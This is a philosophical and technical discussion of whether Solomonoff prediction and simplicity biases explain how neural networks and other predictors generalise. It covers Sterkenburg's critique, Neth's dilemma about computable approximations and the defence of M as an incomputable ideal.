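Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, argue that explanations of this kind get their credibility from classical learning theory, which concerns how limited a class of models is rather than how simple each model is. In that theory, a method provably generalises if it chooses from a sufficiently limited class, because few of the models can fit the data by luck. The models themselves need not be simple, so a class of 20 very long programs has the same guarantee as a class of 20 short ones. Conversely, the sine curves sin(αx) have only one adjustable number, α, but together they can fit any labels on arbitrarily large, suitably chosen sets of points.

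Neural networks do not fit this theory because they can learn even random labels almost perfectly, so their model class is not limited enough. Newer explanations are therefore based on the idea that training favours simple individual models. Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that no theorem connects the simplicity of an individual model with generalisation, and that the word "simplicity" therefore makes an unargued assumption look like a familiar principle.

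The limit on test error that Goldblum and colleagues use holds for any weights fixed before seeing the data, so it is not such a theorem, even though it favours models with short descriptions. If a very complicated model were given a short code word, its guarantee would be equally strong. The limit is tighter when the weights suit the data. The objection therefore survives in a slightly different form, because we still have to explain why a network's implicit weights suit real data. Mingard and colleagues provide evidence that they do, without proving that they must.

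Sterkenburg similarly argues that M is reliable in every computable environment because of dominance, a property M has however one writes it down. He says it is unclear what Occam's razor adds to this explanation of good prediction.

Dominance explains why a predictor is reliable in the long run, but it cannot alone explain why one does well early on, because the weights also matter when the amount of data is finite. A preference for short programs can help explain early success, but only if the environments people meet have short programs on the chosen machine.

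### Whether every predictor approximates M

Sterkenburg objects to the common explanation that practical predictors work because they approximate M, arguing that every computable predictor fits this description. For any such predictor, one can choose a universal machine and limits on its programs that make it the approximation. For example, suppose the predictor that always assigns probability 0.9 to a 1 has the code word 0, and all other predictors have code words of more than 1,000 bits that begin with 1. An approximation that ignores code words longer than 1,000 bits then contains only the 0.9 predictor.

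Any predictor can just as easily be described as preferring simplicity, because it corresponds to a code with short code words for the strings to which it assigns high probability. For the 0.9 predictor, a long run of 1s is the simplest string of its length. Sterkenburg therefore sees the resemblance between networks and a Lempel-Ziv compressor as a starting point for research into one particular bias, not as a sign that networks approximate a universal one. Every usable method has such a bias and fails in some environments, and he thinks researchers should study which environments suit each method rather than aim for universality.

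This objection defeats claims of approximation that don't specify the universal machine. If one fixes the machine first, the approximation gap η is a definite number, and it will be large for most predictors. The claim is therefore meaningful for networks trained on a mixture specified beforehand, but not yet for language models. Goldblum and colleagues also acknowledge that transformers do limited computation per input, which prevents them from running many of the short algorithms that would generalise well.

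### Neth's dilemma

In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, Sven Neth argues that the usual replies to two well-known objections to M conflict. The first objection is that M's predictions depend on the choice of universal machine, and defenders reply that predictions from different machines converge with enough data. The second is that nobody can compute M, and defenders reply that people can use computable approximations.

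However, the approximations need not converge. By Putnam's argument, each of them gives probability zero to some computable sequence, and different approximations may exclude different sequences. For example, one forecaster may treat the sequence as fair coin flips, while another gives equal weight to fair coin flips and to the sequence of all 0s. After ten 0s, the second forecaster is 99.9% sure that only 0s will follow. The first gives that outcome probability zero, and further 0s increase the disagreement. Neth cites a theorem that any forecaster who gives positive probability to something another forecaster excludes must also give positive probability to this kind of growing disagreement.

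One possible solution is to accept only approximations that exclude the same things. Neth answers that this requires assuming more about the world than that it is computable, and M was supposed to make such extra assumptions unnecessary. Another possibility is to treat M as one's real beliefs and the approximations as tools for calculating them. Neth doubts that any physical agent could hold beliefs it cannot compute.

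The dilemma is serious for anyone who wants a single objective starting point for all reasoning, but it matters less for limited ensembles. If two limited ensembles both give the environment positive weight, their predictions converge to the true probabilities, and so to each other, with probability 1. Neth says that the result does not trouble subjective Bayesians, who already accept that starting weights express personal assumptions.

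### The defence of an unreachable ideal

Solomonoff knew that M was incomputable but still thought it could serve as "a kind of 'gold standard' for induction systems". On this view, M describes prediction without limits on time and memory, and a method improves as it gets more of both. Sterkenburg compares this with ideal epistemology, which studies standards of rationality that people can approach but never meet. The philosopher Jennifer Carr defends the value of such standards. The growth of computing power in machine learning might look like progress towards M.

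An incomputable predictor can still be useful as an ideal. It can supply a target for training, as it did for Grau-Moya and colleagues, and it can show which losses come from limited computation. But Sterkenburg notes that it gives little guidance on which universal machine to use or which approximations work better in the short term. He thinks its advice amounts to little more than including as many hypotheses as possible. The ideal also does not resolve Neth's dilemma, because its best property is reliability in every computable environment, and no version that someone can run has that property.

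Hutter defends M against a different complaint, that nature may not be computable. He argues that M does well even in some incomputable environments, and the inequality at the start of this section explains why. Suppose a coin's bias is a number that no program can calculate. The Krichevsky-Trofimov estimate is computable, and over a million tosses it loses at most about 11 bits more than the true bias would. M's expected extra loss is therefore at most about 11 bits plus the length of a short program for the estimate and a constant. So M can predict well in an incomputable environment if some computable predictor does nearly as well as the true probabilities. This argument does not help a limited ensemble that contains no such predictor.

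Goldblum and colleagues partly answer the demand for restrictive assumptions by recommending an ensemble that includes many possibilities and gives less weight to the less likely ones. A poor choice of weights then delays learning of the included possibilities but does not prevent it. This is an advantage over excluding possibilities, but every computable ensemble still leaves some out, and if a possibility's weight is small enough, the data can run out before it is learned.

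### Optimality, resemblance and explanation

People often conflate three claims: that M is optimal in its class, that practical ensembles resemble M, and that this resemblance explains their success.

The universal semimeasure M is provably optimal relative to the predictors in its class, but an ensemble of three coin-like predictors has the same kind of guarantee relative to its own members. Such a guarantee explains an ensemble's success only if its class contains something close to the environment.

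Whether a practical ensemble resembles M is an empirical question, and the answer may depend on which feature one measures. Mingard and colleagues found starting probabilities that fall with complexity roughly as M's weights do, but they studied functions of seven bits and used a compressor in place of Kolmogorov complexity. An ensemble whose weights match M's in a small setting may still predict differently from M in a large one. A small average gap between the ensemble's predictions and those of a specified mixture is stronger evidence, but it still allows large errors in rare environments.

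The claim that limited ensembles predict well because they resemble M is causal, so supporting it requires changing the resemblance while keeping other things the same. The experiment with Boolean functions comes closest to this, since weakening the networks' bias towards simplicity made them generalise worse on simple functions. This result supports the claim that the bias helps, which is weaker than the claim that networks succeed because they approximate M. Other ensembles, such as random forests, predict well without much resemblance to M.
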